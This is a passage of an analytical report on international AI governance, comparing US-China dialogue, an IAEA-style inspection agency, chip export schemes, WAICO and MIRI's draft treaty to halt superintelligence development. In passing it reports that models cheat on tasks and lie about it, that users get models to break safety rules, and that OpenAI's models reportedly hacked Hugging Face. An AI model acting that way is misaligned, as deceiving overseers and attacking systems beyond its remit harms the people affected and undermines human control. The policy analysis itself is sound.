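Bucknall and colleagues consider a much smaller kind of cooperation, joint research on particular safety problems. They ask whether work in each area would make AI more capable in general, help the rival more, expose other secrets or give someone a chance to do harm. The table gives an example and a main danger for each of the four areas they examined.

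| Area | Example of joint work | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Methods for proving how much compute a training run used | A hidden flaw could let one side fake compliance |
| Protocols | A common definition of an AI incident | One side could shape the standard to favour its own companies |
| Infrastructure | Shared compute or research software | A partner could misuse it or plant a backdoor |
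| Evaluations | Tests of whether a model could help build biological weapons | The tests could reveal national security secrets |

They judge verification and protocols the most suitable areas for joint work. Verification research need not make models more capable, and the partners could publish their designs and pay outsiders to look for flaws, which would make it harder to keep a flaw hidden. Writing protocols mostly means agreeing on what both sides already know.

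This kind of work has Cold War precedents. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. It was safer if Soviet weapons had them too, and the designs revealed little about American weapons. The two countries later jointly developed methods for verifying limits on nuclear tests.

American and Chinese scientists already collaborate. Since 2017, Chinese researchers have been the most common foreign co-authors of American papers on AI safety, according to Bucknall and colleagues, although most of those papers have no foreign author. The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing have held 14 rounds of unofficial talks on AI and security since 2019.

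Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in the Tsinghua essay collection *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, support cooperation well short of a joint laboratory. Xiao Qian favours more expert dialogue, better communication about major incidents and joint discussions of safety testing. Sun Chenghao prefers to start with less sensitive subjects, such as classifying risks or using AI for disaster forecasting, because the two countries don't trust each other enough to be very open about strategic weapons. He also rejects any "G2", an arrangement in which the two countries would run global AI governance between them. OpenSeek would look very much like a G2 to other countries.

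American supporters of dialogue have similar priorities. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), Ryan Hass and David Edelman discuss the two countries' shared worries about AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological threats. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, Chow (2026) reports a less idealistic reason for safety talks from former American officials, who say the talks give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. Because this reasoning is public, Chinese officials may be careful about what they disclose.

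The two governments have gone about as far as these scholars recommend. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that before the two presidents met in September 2026, their negotiators discussed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. According to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), the presidents then agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on risks and benefits, with a round planned for November. The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

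Joint testing might be the next step. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* calls testing frontier models before release the strongest point of agreement between the two countries. Elon Musk has proposed that leading American and Chinese companies evaluate each other's models before release, according to *Musk calls for cooperation between US, China AI labs* (Ruberry, 2026). But testers need large numbers of answers from a model, and a rival company could use those answers to train its own models by distillation. Each country could instead run an agreed set of tests on its own models, if the other could check that the results were genuine.

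## An agency that inspects but does not build

An international agency could do that checking without building any models. The usual precedent is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957. Its inspectors visit plants that countries run themselves, an arrangement much like the one the 1946 consultants rejected.

An AI agency of this kind would let American and Chinese companies keep their chips, models and profits. Both governments could accept that more easily than a joint laboratory, but the agency would have less power over them. Governments and companies have also proposed or set up some similar-sounding bodies that could not inspect anything.

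### How the IAEA works

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. Each declares its nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors measure the material, take samples and compare the results with each plant's records. Between visits, cameras monitor the storage areas, and seals show whether anyone has opened a container. The agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough for a bomb. It aims to detect the loss of that much separated plutonium within about a month, because a state might need only weeks to turn it into a weapon.

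Inspectors report a suspected violation to the agency's director general, who passes it to the 35-country Board of Governors. The outgoing Board chooses 13 of the countries, mainly those most advanced in nuclear technology, which in practice gives the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France permanent seats. The agency's full membership elects the other 22. Each country on the Board has one vote, and a simple majority can find a state in breach. The Board can then cut off the agency's technical help, but for binding sanctions it has to refer the case to the UN Security Council, where the same five countries each have a veto.

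In June 2011 the IAEA's Board referred Syria to the Security Council for secretly building a reactor. Russia and China voted against the referral, and the Council took no action. North Korea's case reached the Council in 1993, but the country left the Non-Proliferation Treaty ten years later and tested a bomb in 2006. Even so, North Korea is the only country to have built a bomb after accepting inspection of all its nuclear material. Inspections don't fully explain this record, since American protection also gave allies such as Germany and Japan less reason to want a bomb.

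The five countries with vetoes are also the five that the NPT allows to keep nuclear weapons. They don't have to accept inspections, although they have volunteered some civilian plants. The IAEA has therefore never had to restrain the leading nuclear powers, whereas an AI agency's main purpose would be to restrain the two leaders in AI.

### What an AI agency would check

Belfield proposes an International AI Agency with the IAEA's three main jobs: setting safety standards, monitoring compliance and spreading the benefits of the technology. Countries without frontier developers would have a reason to join because the agency would help them acquire skills and computing power.

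National regulators would do most of the licensing. At first, companies would have to notify their government before any training run above 10^26 FLOP. Later they would also have to submit evidence that the run was acceptably safe, as operators of nuclear power stations do for their plants. Eventually they might need permission to start the run and separate permission to release the model. The agency would align the national rules and check that governments enforced them.

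The agency's own monitoring would begin with easy tasks, such as checking whether companies had published the safety policies they promised. It would then try remote monitoring of chips, and finally send inspectors to the largest data centres. The inspectors might examine a few randomly chosen racks for signs of tampering with the monitoring equipment. Much of that equipment still needs developing.

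The number of sites would be manageable. Completing a training run of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days takes about 32,000 H100s at 40% utilisation, and that many chips cost roughly $1 billion. The world's 17.1 million H100-equivalents could form at most about 530 clusters of that size, and the IAEA already covers more than a thousand nuclear facilities. But a developer could split a run among smaller sites, so inspectors could not ignore those entirely.

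Belfield wants the limit to rise over time so that it always covers only a few models. That would keep the inspectors' workload small, but the models that fall below even a fixed limit become more capable each year, and raising the limit would exempt still more capable ones.

An earlier proposal by Robert Trager and colleagues, which Belfield discusses, would have an agency certify countries instead of inspecting companies, much as the International Civil Aviation Organization audits national safety regulators. Companies would have to reveal fewer secrets. But the system relies on honest regulators, and in a race between governments, a regulator may be helping to hide violations.

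Companies are likely to resist inspections of either kind. In the 1990s, the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied against a system for verifying compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention because it feared losing trade secrets. An AI developer has at least as much to lose if an inspector leaks its training methods.

### Chips as the reward for compliance

Belfield would back up the agency with a Secure Chips Agreement, his "NPT for AI". The NPT allows exports of nuclear material and equipment only to countries that accept IAEA safeguards. Under the chip agreement, exporters would sell large numbers of advanced AI chips only to countries that complied with the AI agency's standards.

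The exporters would start by giving each chip an identification number and recording its owners in a registry. The registry could begin with reports from only Nvidia, the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. If a chip went missing, auditors could hold its last registered owner responsible. Later chips might include hardware that reports their location or disables them unless their permission to run is regularly renewed.

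Only the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea would have to take part, since they control the essential steps in chip production. The agreement would not affect ordinary electronics, because fewer than one in 400,000 of the world's chips are advanced AI chips. A country that broke the rules would keep the chips it had, but Belfield argues that these would soon be too old for it to compete.

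The threat would work best against countries that depend on imports and are not in the lead. Belfield mentions the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia as likely to resent it. The agreement would have the least force against the United States and China, the two countries whose race it was meant to control. China can't legally buy the most advanced chips now, so it would lose little by staying out. The United States designs most of the chips, and its allies would hesitate to cut off the country that protects them.

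China would have a reason to comply, because it could then buy advanced chips legally. Washington would have to keep allowing those sales even if China used the chips to catch up. Belfield expects an agency made up of American allies without China, because of general hostility between the two powers, Chinese objections to the export controls and American fears of espionage. In that form, the agency would help the allies trust one another but would not give Washington or Beijing any assurance about the other.

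Countries outside the alliance may see the scheme as a way to keep them behind. At the UN Security Council in September 2026, Pakistan warned that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology" (Roytburg 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). Many countries have made the same complaint about the NPT, which allows only some states to have nuclear weapons.

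National rules would also be an unstable foundation. When Belfield wrote in September 2024, an American executive order required companies to report their largest training runs. President Trump revoked the order four months later.

### Who would run the agency

The United States pays about a quarter of the IAEA's regular budget. In 1982 it suspended its participation for several months after other members rejected Israel's credentials. An AI agency with similar funding would be open to the same pressure. Equal contributions from Washington and Beijing would prevent either from dominating through money, but each could still cripple the agency by not paying. A reserve covering two or three years of costs would weaken that threat, and would be cheap compared with a frontier laboratory.

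Finding staff would be harder. Most people who know how to inspect a frontier training run learned it at a few companies, many of them American. The IAEA lets states refuse particular inspectors. If an AI agency did the same, China could turn away former OpenAI engineers, and the United States former DeepSeek engineers. Inspectors from other countries would be more acceptable but mostly less experienced. Middle powers could gain influence by training them. A British government institute already tests both American and Chinese models.

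The agency would also depend on developers for much of its technical knowledge. If American companies supplied most of the tests and monitoring tools, Chinese officials would worry about hidden flaws in the tools and about standards written to suit American models. An agency that never trained a frontier model could study existing ones, but would probably learn about new methods after the companies did.

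OpenAI has backed a body that the United States would lead, with China as a member, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026), which cites a Bloomberg report from May 2026. The body would develop safety benchmarks, share information about risks and coordinate policy on high-risk uses of AI. The article mentions no power to inspect a data centre or refuse permission for a training run.

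Such a body could still give its leader influence. If governments came to treat its benchmarks as the definition of a safe model, whoever wrote them could favour some developers over others. OpenAI would benefit from tests that suited its models. China would have little reason to accept American leadership of a body that offered no inspections of American laboratories in return, especially as China has founded its own organisation.

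### China's organisation and Britain's compact

On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes an independent body that would promote cooperation and steer AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". By 9 November the ministry counted 38 founding members, according to Yicai's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026).

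The members include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and South Africa, but no major Western democracy. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, lists only Belarus, Serbia and Georgia under Europe in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reports that China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November. China was the first country to ratify it, and the agreement needs three ratifications to take effect.

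WAICO covers only civilian AI. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, went through the agreement article by article and lists functions that include matching countries that need AI with suppliers, training people, coordinating technical standards and encouraging open-source development. None of the listed functions involves inspecting a developer or licensing a model.

China has no veto in the Council, WAICO's decision-making body. The Council first tries to reach consensus. If that fails, two-thirds of the members present and voting can decide, provided that at least two-thirds of all members attend. With 38 members, 26 would have to attend, and 18 of those could pass a decision if nobody abstained. Magliveras warns that the rules would work very differently just after the agreement took effect. With only three members, two could hold a meeting, and one of them could pass a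 decision alone if the other abstained.

China would have influence in other ways. It hosts WAICO, and most other members have limited AI capabilities, so they will probably get much of their technology and training from Chinese suppliers. Companies may also contribute money if the Council approves, so Chinese developers could fund programmes that spread their products. SESEC leaves open whether WAICO will spread Chinese-led standards. The CIA expected Moscow to steer Intersputnik, its satellite organisation, in much the same way.

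A post on the international law site Völkerrechtsblog argues that WAICO should become more like the IAEA, with authority to set common safety standards and monitor compliance. Magliveras thinks WAICO might eventually issue binding principles without another treaty. But those principles would bind few frontier developers outside China, and any member can leave after giving a year's notice.

Britain is taking a different route through the G20, the group of large economies that includes both the United States and China. On 30 November 2026, the UK Prime Minister's Office announced that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

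The G20's membership would suit the purpose much better than WAICO's. But the G20 has no inspectors or permanent staff, and it works by consensus, so Washington or Beijing could remove anything it disliked from the text. President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. The most important part of the British plan is its promise of independent checks, whose value will depend on who chooses the checkers and whether a developer can refuse them.

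### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026, in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November. The May meeting does not seem to have started regular talks on AI, because China's commerce ministry called a discussion in New York that September the first dialogue. Officials had already met once, however, in Geneva in 2024, under President Biden.

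At the September summit, the United States and China agreed to a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. On the day he received Xi, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. Berkowitz points out that the White House did not explain which incidents would be serious enough to report or what each side would tell the other.

In the summer of 2026, according to Roytburg, OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a company that distributes open AI models. If such an attack had hit a Chinese bank, Beijing might have taken it for an American government operation, and a prompt warning could have prevented retaliation. But OpenAI would have had to tell Washington quickly, and Washington would have had to admit to Beijing that an American developer had lost control of its models. Neither government has published rules that would require such disclosures.

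On 10 November, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, but he did not commit either of them to slowing development (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

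It is unclear whether the round of talks planned for November took place. EconoTimes still described it as due on 17 November, just before the presidents met in Shenzhen. The result Bessent publicised afterwards concerned weapons. He said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). In his fuller remarks, quoted in *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026), he ruled out autonomous AI only for "major military actions".

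This understanding between Trump and Xi goes further than the statement that Biden and Xi made in November 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But the evidence for it is an American official's account in a television interview, and nobody has defined what counts as a major action. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the understanding will work. An outsider could hardly check compliance, since a weapon that needs an officer's approval looks the same as one that does not. The understanding also places no limit on the models that either country trains.

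All these bodies would exchange information or coordinate policy, but few could do more. The table compares their powers to inspect developers and stop a project.

| Arrangement | Members | Power to inspect | Power to stop a project |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | About 180 countries | Yes, but only at volunteered plants in the five recognised nuclear powers | None of its own; it refers cases to the Security Council |
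| Belfield's agency and chip agreement | Probably the United States and its allies | Yes, at a late stage | National regulators could refuse permission; exporters could withhold chips |
| Body backed by OpenAI | The United States as leader, China and other governments | None reported | None reported |
| WAICO | 38 founding members, including China and Russia | No | No |
| Manchester Compact | G20 members, if they agree | "Independent checks", still undefined | None announced |
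| US-China dialogue and incident channel | The two governments | No | No |

### Can a weak agency grow stronger?

The obvious objection is that inspection doesn't slow the AI race, because a company can share its test results and then start a larger training run. In ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), Sarah Kreps, who directs the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, says both governments want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI as a way to compete, which "makes it very difficult to take aggressive action together".

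Belfield replies that agencies gain powers in stages. The IAEA's first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power stations, and governments did not agree on the modern system of inspections until the early 1970s. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running a large secret weapons programme, partly at a site they had regularly visited. The agency responded in 1997 by adopting an additional agreement that lets inspectors visit undeclared places at short notice. More than 140 countries have since accepted it.

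Dario Amodei proposed a similar progression for AI at the Security Council in September 2026. According to Roytburg, he wanted governments to begin with agreements that everyone could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. They would then develop ways to verify one another's commitments, and finally build a global alert system. The United States and China have started with a two-country version of the alert system, Amodei's last step, which requires them to give up the least.

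The IAEA's history supports Belfield's reply only in part. Its powers grew because the United States and the Soviet Union, which already had bombs, both wanted to keep other countries from getting them. An AI agency could grow quickly for the same reason if it concentrated on terrorists and smaller states, since the United States and China might willingly fund inspections of everyone else. But to restrain each other, they would have to accept inspections that the nuclear powers never accepted for their weapons programmes. The 1997 agreement also came forty years after the IAEA was founded.

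Some of the early work could go faster if governments did not wait for a treaty. In the early 1960s the United States voluntarily opened several of its reactors to the IAEA, including a commercial power station in Massachusetts. Inspectors gained experience, and other countries could see that inspections did not ruin the business. Washington and Beijing could each volunteer one large data centre in the same way, and withdraw it if inspectors learned more than they should.

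## A treaty that halts work on superintelligence

The strictest rules proposed for an inspection agency to enforce would bind the United States and China as tightly as everyone else. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group, propose a ban on training new models of even near-frontier size. Two of MIRI's leaders, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argued in a 2025 book that superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone.

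The draft has fifteen articles with commentary. It defines superintelligence as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The ban would last, possibly for decades, until developers could build such a system safely.

### The case for a long halt

The halt is meant to give researchers time to solve alignment, the problem of making an AI reliably pursue what people intend. A model's behaviour comes from training, and nobody can read its goals from its weights or edit the weights to give it better ones. Users can still get models to break their safety rules, and models sometimes cheat on tasks and lie about it. Scher and colleagues expect harder problems as models become more capable, and a mistake with a superintelligence might be impossible to correct.

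Nobody knows how large a training run would have to be to produce a dangerous model. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk about an earlier draft, Scher (2025) compares the situation to driving towards a cliff in fog, where the sensible thing is to brake.

Scher and colleagues say a five-year pause might substantially reduce the risk but might also be too short. Governments would need years to prepare for mass unemployment and for the power that advanced AI could give a few people. An agreement built to last decades could end early if the problems turned out to be easier than expected. The agreement would also have to cover everyone. They estimate that an American pause would gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a joint pause that other countries ignored would gain a couple of years.

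These proposals rely heavily on the view, common among experts, that AI has roughly a 10% chance of causing human extinction. In a 2023 survey, 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction if AI came to outperform people at every task. These are opinions about something that has never happened, and the true figure could be far higher or lower. But even a 1% chance of killing everyone would be much too high in any other industry, so the case for slowing down holds even if the estimate is quite uncertain.

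It is less clear that a halt could last for decades. If it collapsed after fifteen years, the race might resume among more countries, with alignment still unsolved. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaders might one day have to either tolerate the risk of a rival's covert project or abandon the agreement and build superintelligence themselves.

### What developers could still train

The agreement would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP. Developers would need approval and supervision for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, but could carry out smaller ones freely. A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP would apply to further training of finished models, including those that predate the agreement. People could keep using these older models, many of which anyone can download.

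The upper limit is the same as in the MAGIC proposal and a thousandth of the one in MacAskill's. A run of that size costs about a million dollars, according to MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, so a run of 10^22 FLOP would cost roughly $10,000. An American and a Chinese inspector would have to be on site for every project between those sizes and approve the run in writing. The developer would also have to show its code and training data to the Coalition Technical Body, the agreement's secretariat, which could pause the run if the model looked worrying. The secretariat could make exceptions for work such as medical technology, self-driving vehicles and safety tests.

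MIRI would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can measure a model's abilities until it exists, and by then it may be too late. MIRI calls the upper limit on training compute a gamble that 10^24 FLOP is too little to train a superintelligence with the methods and data available when the halt begins.

### Why sixteen chips

Owners would have to declare any cluster of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s and keep it at a site open to inspectors. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals would own that many. Large data centres could stay where they were, under the same owners. Owners of smaller clusters above the threshold would move them to shared sites and use them remotely.

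The training-time formula shows how this rule supports the FLOP limits. Scher and colleagues assume that developers use a less precise kind of arithmetic, which doubles an H100's top speed to about 2 × 10^15 FLOP per second, and reach 50% utilisation. Sixteen chips would then need

10^24 / (16 × 2 × 10^15 × 0.5) = 6.25 × 10^7 seconds

or about two years, to reach the banned range. At standard precision and 40% utilisation they would need about five. The table gives the times for other clusters under the faster assumption, with the date by which Scher and colleagues expect the authorities to have registered clusters of each size.

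| H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10^22 FLOP | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Registered by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 seconds | 2.8 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years | Year 2 |
| 1 | 117 days | 32 years | Never |

The owner of an undeclared 16-chip cluster could thus reach the supervised range within about a week, but would need about two years to reach the banned one. Ten such owners working together could in principle reach the banned range in 73 days. The draft therefore treats chips that work on the same job as one cluster, wherever they are, though enforcing this depends on finding the chips.

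Article V gives governments 120 days to find and move every cluster above the limit, but according to the appendix, finding the smallest ones would take about two years. MIRI also admits that inspectors probably can't monitor clusters of 16 chips reliably.

### Control from the factory onwards

Inspectors would follow new AI chips, and the specialised memory that goes into them, from the factory through packaging, assembly and sale until they are installed at a declared site. A factory that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Scher guesses that only about three factories in the world make the main processors, which would make monitoring more practical. Washington and Beijing could also cap annual production at a level that lets countries replace old chips but not build up a stockpile.

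The trade rules would give China a considerable incentive to join. Sales of AI chips between members would normally go ahead, so China could legally buy advanced ones again. Sales of chipmaking machines would need the consent of both the United States and China. Scher and colleagues are stricter about machines because chips last only a few years, whereas a country could join, use the machines to build factories, and then leave with decades of production ahead of it. China would probably see the rule on machines as a way to keep it dependent on foreign chips.

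### The ban on research

Limits on compute would fail if researchers kept finding ways to train equally capable models with less of it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP to train today would take 10^22 in a little over four years, and nobody would have to report it. In a later analysis, MIRI suggests that the factor might be 60 for catching up with existing models, which would cut that time to about fourteen months.

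Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven, or nearly two years' progress at the usual rate. An entirely different approach to AI might need far less compute than today's methods. A reader commenting on MIRI's explanation of the limits thinks superintelligence might take only 10^20 FLOP. One H100 could supply that in 27 hours, so if the reader is right, inspecting chips could not prevent superintelligence.

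The draft therefore restricts research into four things: better methods for training general-purpose AI, ways to train across scattered sites that escape inspection, more efficient AI chips, and better ways to manufacture them. The secretariat would decide which work could continue under supervision and which work nobody could carry out, fund, teach or publish. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would remain unrestricted if it did not advance general capabilities.

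In his talk, Scher calls a ban like this "only a little crazy", though many people think it is unthinkable, and he lists precedents. An American law of 1946 treats information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone thinks of it. The Supreme Court has never ruled on whether this is constitutional, and the government dropped the best-known case, against a magazine that planned to publish how the hydrogen bomb works. Until 1996 the United States also classed encryption software as a weapon for export purposes. That precedent is discouraging, because strong encryption spread around the world anyway and the government relaxed most of the rules.

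Enforcing the ban would require monitoring AI researchers. Scher and colleagues put the technical staff of the top AI companies at about 5,000 and think only a few hundred are critical to frontier work. But about 70,000 people attend the leading AI conferences, and millions know the basics. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, keep track of where they worked, and place auditors in some organisations. Officials from a researcher's own government could sit in on the interview to prevent misconduct, which would make it hard for a Chinese scientist to reveal a secret Chinese project. The draft's anonymous reporting channels and promise of asylum for whistleblowers and their families are meant to compensate for this.

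Scher considers verifying the research ban one of the plan's weak points, and warns that it would become much harder if AIs did the research. Inspectors would then have to know what people were asking existing models to do, as well as whether anyone was training new ones. This problem has already begun, because AI does a growing share of the research at the leading companies.

### Two governments, two vetoes

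An Executive Council would run the agreement, with the United States and China as its only initial members. They would fund the secretariat, appoint its director and decide everything by consensus, and either could veto the secretariat's actions. In an emergency, the director could immediately tighten the FLOP limits, the cluster limit or the research rules, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless both governments approved it.

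The vetoes would also protect violators. A member that suspected a hidden data centre could request an inspection at 24 hours' notice, but the Council would have to agree unanimously, so China and the United States could each block inspections of sites on their own territory. Neither could be outvoted on whether it had broken the rules. The draft thus gives a veto to each of the two governments most able to cheat, whereas Baruch had wanted to take the veto away from violators.

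Scher and colleagues rely instead on each side's spies and satellites. The secretariat would have to pass everything it learned, unfiltered, to both governments, which would each draw their own conclusions. This is realistic because neither government would trust an international body with its survival. But a government that found proof of cheating would have no neutral authority to confirm it to the rest of the world.

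An earlier version of the treaty, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, was published on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It gave every member state a vote in an annual conference and set up a 15-seat council of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states. A majority of the council could order an inspection, so eight votes would have been enough with every member present. The later draft drops these provisions in favor of terms that Washington and Beijing might sign.

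Other countries would lose most of their influence under the change. They could suggest amendments, attend a review conference every three years and join some discussions by invitation, but the United States and China could amend the agreement without their consent. This is close to the "G2" that Sun Chenghao rejects. Scher and colleagues leave room for more Council members and expect countries with leverage over the chip supply to bargain for seats. Taiwan could take part without signing by accepting inspections under a separate arrangement, as it does with the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

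Middle powers might also act first. On the forum LessWrong, eva b outlines a coalition of middle powers that would try to deter anyone, including superpowers, from building superintelligence. The coalition could borrow this draft's inspection and research rules.

### Outsiders, violators and leavers

Countries that stayed out of the treaty could not freely buy AI chips, the machines that make them, or ordinary processors made with technology from about 2011 or later. Such processors are in nearly every current phone and laptop. MIRI also suggests that members ban imports of AI services from these countries. Countries that joined would get access to the coalition's computing clusters, and poorer ones would get technical help. The research ban would still apply to researchers who went abroad, so a company could not avoid it by moving its scientists to a country outside the agreement. Members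 would also fund safer work for former AI researchers, making these researchers more expensive for countries outside the agreement to hire.

If sanctions failed, Article XII would let a member sabotage, seize or bomb the facilities of anyone trying to build superintelligence. Force would be a last resort except in emergencies. The attacker would have to limit the damage, explain itself publicly and stop once the threat had ended, and other members would promise not to retaliate. The draft presumes that anyone who breaks the training limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. A million-dollar training run in a country that never signed could therefore be grounds for an attack, though the response would still have to be proportionate.

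Scher and colleagues cite the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's uranium enrichment, the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran in June 2025, and the bombing of Iraq in 1998. Neither Iran nor Iraq could strike back with nuclear weapons, but China and the United States could. A promise not to treat an attack as aggression would do very little to restrain them once missiles had hit a data centre. The clause might work as intended against smaller countries, but it would also give the strongest members a legal argument for attacks they wanted to make for other reasons. The Council would review each attack afterwards, but the United States or China could block any finding against itself.

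A country could leave with 12 months' notice, but first it would have to hand over or disable its declared chip clusters and its advanced chipmaking equipment. For the United States, that would include most of about 12 million H100-equivalents, which at $30,000 each are worth about $370 billion in total. Scher and colleagues know of no precedent for such a rule, and they note that sanctions did not stop North Korea after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A superpower that had decided to race for superintelligence would surely keep its chips. Scher and colleagues mention stronger safeguards, such as switches that would let each country permanently disable the other's clusters, but leave them out of the draft treaty.

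### A shared power to prevent

Under this agreement, the United States and China would share the power to stop AI work, including almost any new training project in the member countries that cost more than about $10,000. Neither country would have superintelligence, so neither could use it to dominate the other. Because they would build nothing together, nobody would need to agree on who kept the weights, whose values a model should follow or how to divide the profits. A joint laboratory could easily fail over these questions.

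The halt would, however, do more to freeze the American technological lead than to erase it, although Scher and colleagues list the surrender of that lead among the drawbacks. American companies would keep their better models and would not have to share them, while Chinese companies could not lawfully train models to match them. The United States would also keep its far larger stock of chips, but it would lose the chance to turn a lead of several months into a decisive one. China might reasonably ask why it should accept second place for decades, although that would be safer than losing a race.

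Scher and colleagues also concede that the agreement would deprive the world of the benefits of more capable AI and hurt industry and financial markets. People could still use existing models to write software and answer medical questions, and developers could build new specialised systems within the rules. But the halt would rule out any medicine or invention that needed a more capable general model. Scher compares the plan with the 1987 treaty that banned ozone-destroying chemicals. The market for those chemicals was about $10 billion, while Nvidia alone was worth $4 trillion when he spoke in 2025. Sales and share values are not directly comparable, but the gap is so large that the ozone treaty offers little reassurance.

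Inspections could also leak secrets. The most sensitive sites, such as military ones, could use more automated checks and admit fewer foreigners. Inspectors would not be allowed to remove data or storage devices, but they would still remember what they had read. Training secrets would be less valuable while nobody could lawfully use them in a large training run, though a country that planned to cheat or leave the treaty would still want them badly.

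The last drawback Scher and colleagues concede is authoritarian misuse, since a government could use the registers of chips and researchers against its critics. They reply that the present course is worse because it could leave between one and ten people in control of a superintelligence. They suggest narrow legal powers and transparency as safeguards. These would work better in countries with independent courts than in China, where the agreement would give the Communist Party an international mandate to watch the country's scientists.

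### Political will

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that there is no political will for this agreement. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) responds that political will for a policy often appears suddenly, and that a near miss or a surge of public support could change governments' minds. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) lists seven examples of rivals who joined forces against a common enemy, including the Soviet Union and the Western powers against Nazi Germany.

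The enemies in these examples were already conquering territory, whereas many people see superintelligence as a prize. MIRI concedes that the threat from superintelligence is less clear but expects it to become clearer. The examples also suggest that alliances against a common enemy are short. The longest, between China's Nationalists and Communists against Japan, formally lasted about ten years, and Nationalist troops attacked a Communist army during that time. A halt to work on superintelligence might have to last several times as long.

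Scher and colleagues sketch six stages, since they do not expect governments to adopt the whole text at once. In the first, the American and Chinese leaders would promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and similar targets, and would begin tracking chips in their own countries. In the second, they would set up secure channels, exchange confidential reports on their most important AI systems every year, and announce large training runs in advance. In the third, they would negotiate limits and test inspection methods together. The full agreement would come fourth, followed by research on alignment and the other unsolved problems, and finally the careful construction of superintelligence.

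The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed to in September 2026 resembles a small part of the second stage, but no limit on training followed. The early stages are useful in themselves and require little sacrifice, whereas the fourth would end the main line of research at some of the world's most valuable companies. Years of good cooperation on the early stages would not make that sacrifice much smaller.

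The proposal also leaves little time to reach an agreement. MIRI chose its limits on the assumption that the treaty would take effect one or two years after November 2025, but one of the proposal's main precedents, the 1991 START treaty on nuclear arms, took nine years of intermittent negotiation. Delay would let more hardware spread and more capable models come into use. The draft does little to restrict what people do with existing models, so if one of those could already automate AI research, stopping new training would not be enough.

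### The way out

AI companies hope to shorten the wait by having AI do the alignment research. Scher and colleagues doubt that early AGI could solve alignment quickly, and they think AI capable enough to do so might be too dangerous to trust. They concede that a very cautious version of the plan might work, but call relying on it an irresponsible gamble. Their proposed research ban could slow alignment work, since some safety methods also make models more capable. The secretariat could permit safety experiments above the training limit, but either superpower could veto them.

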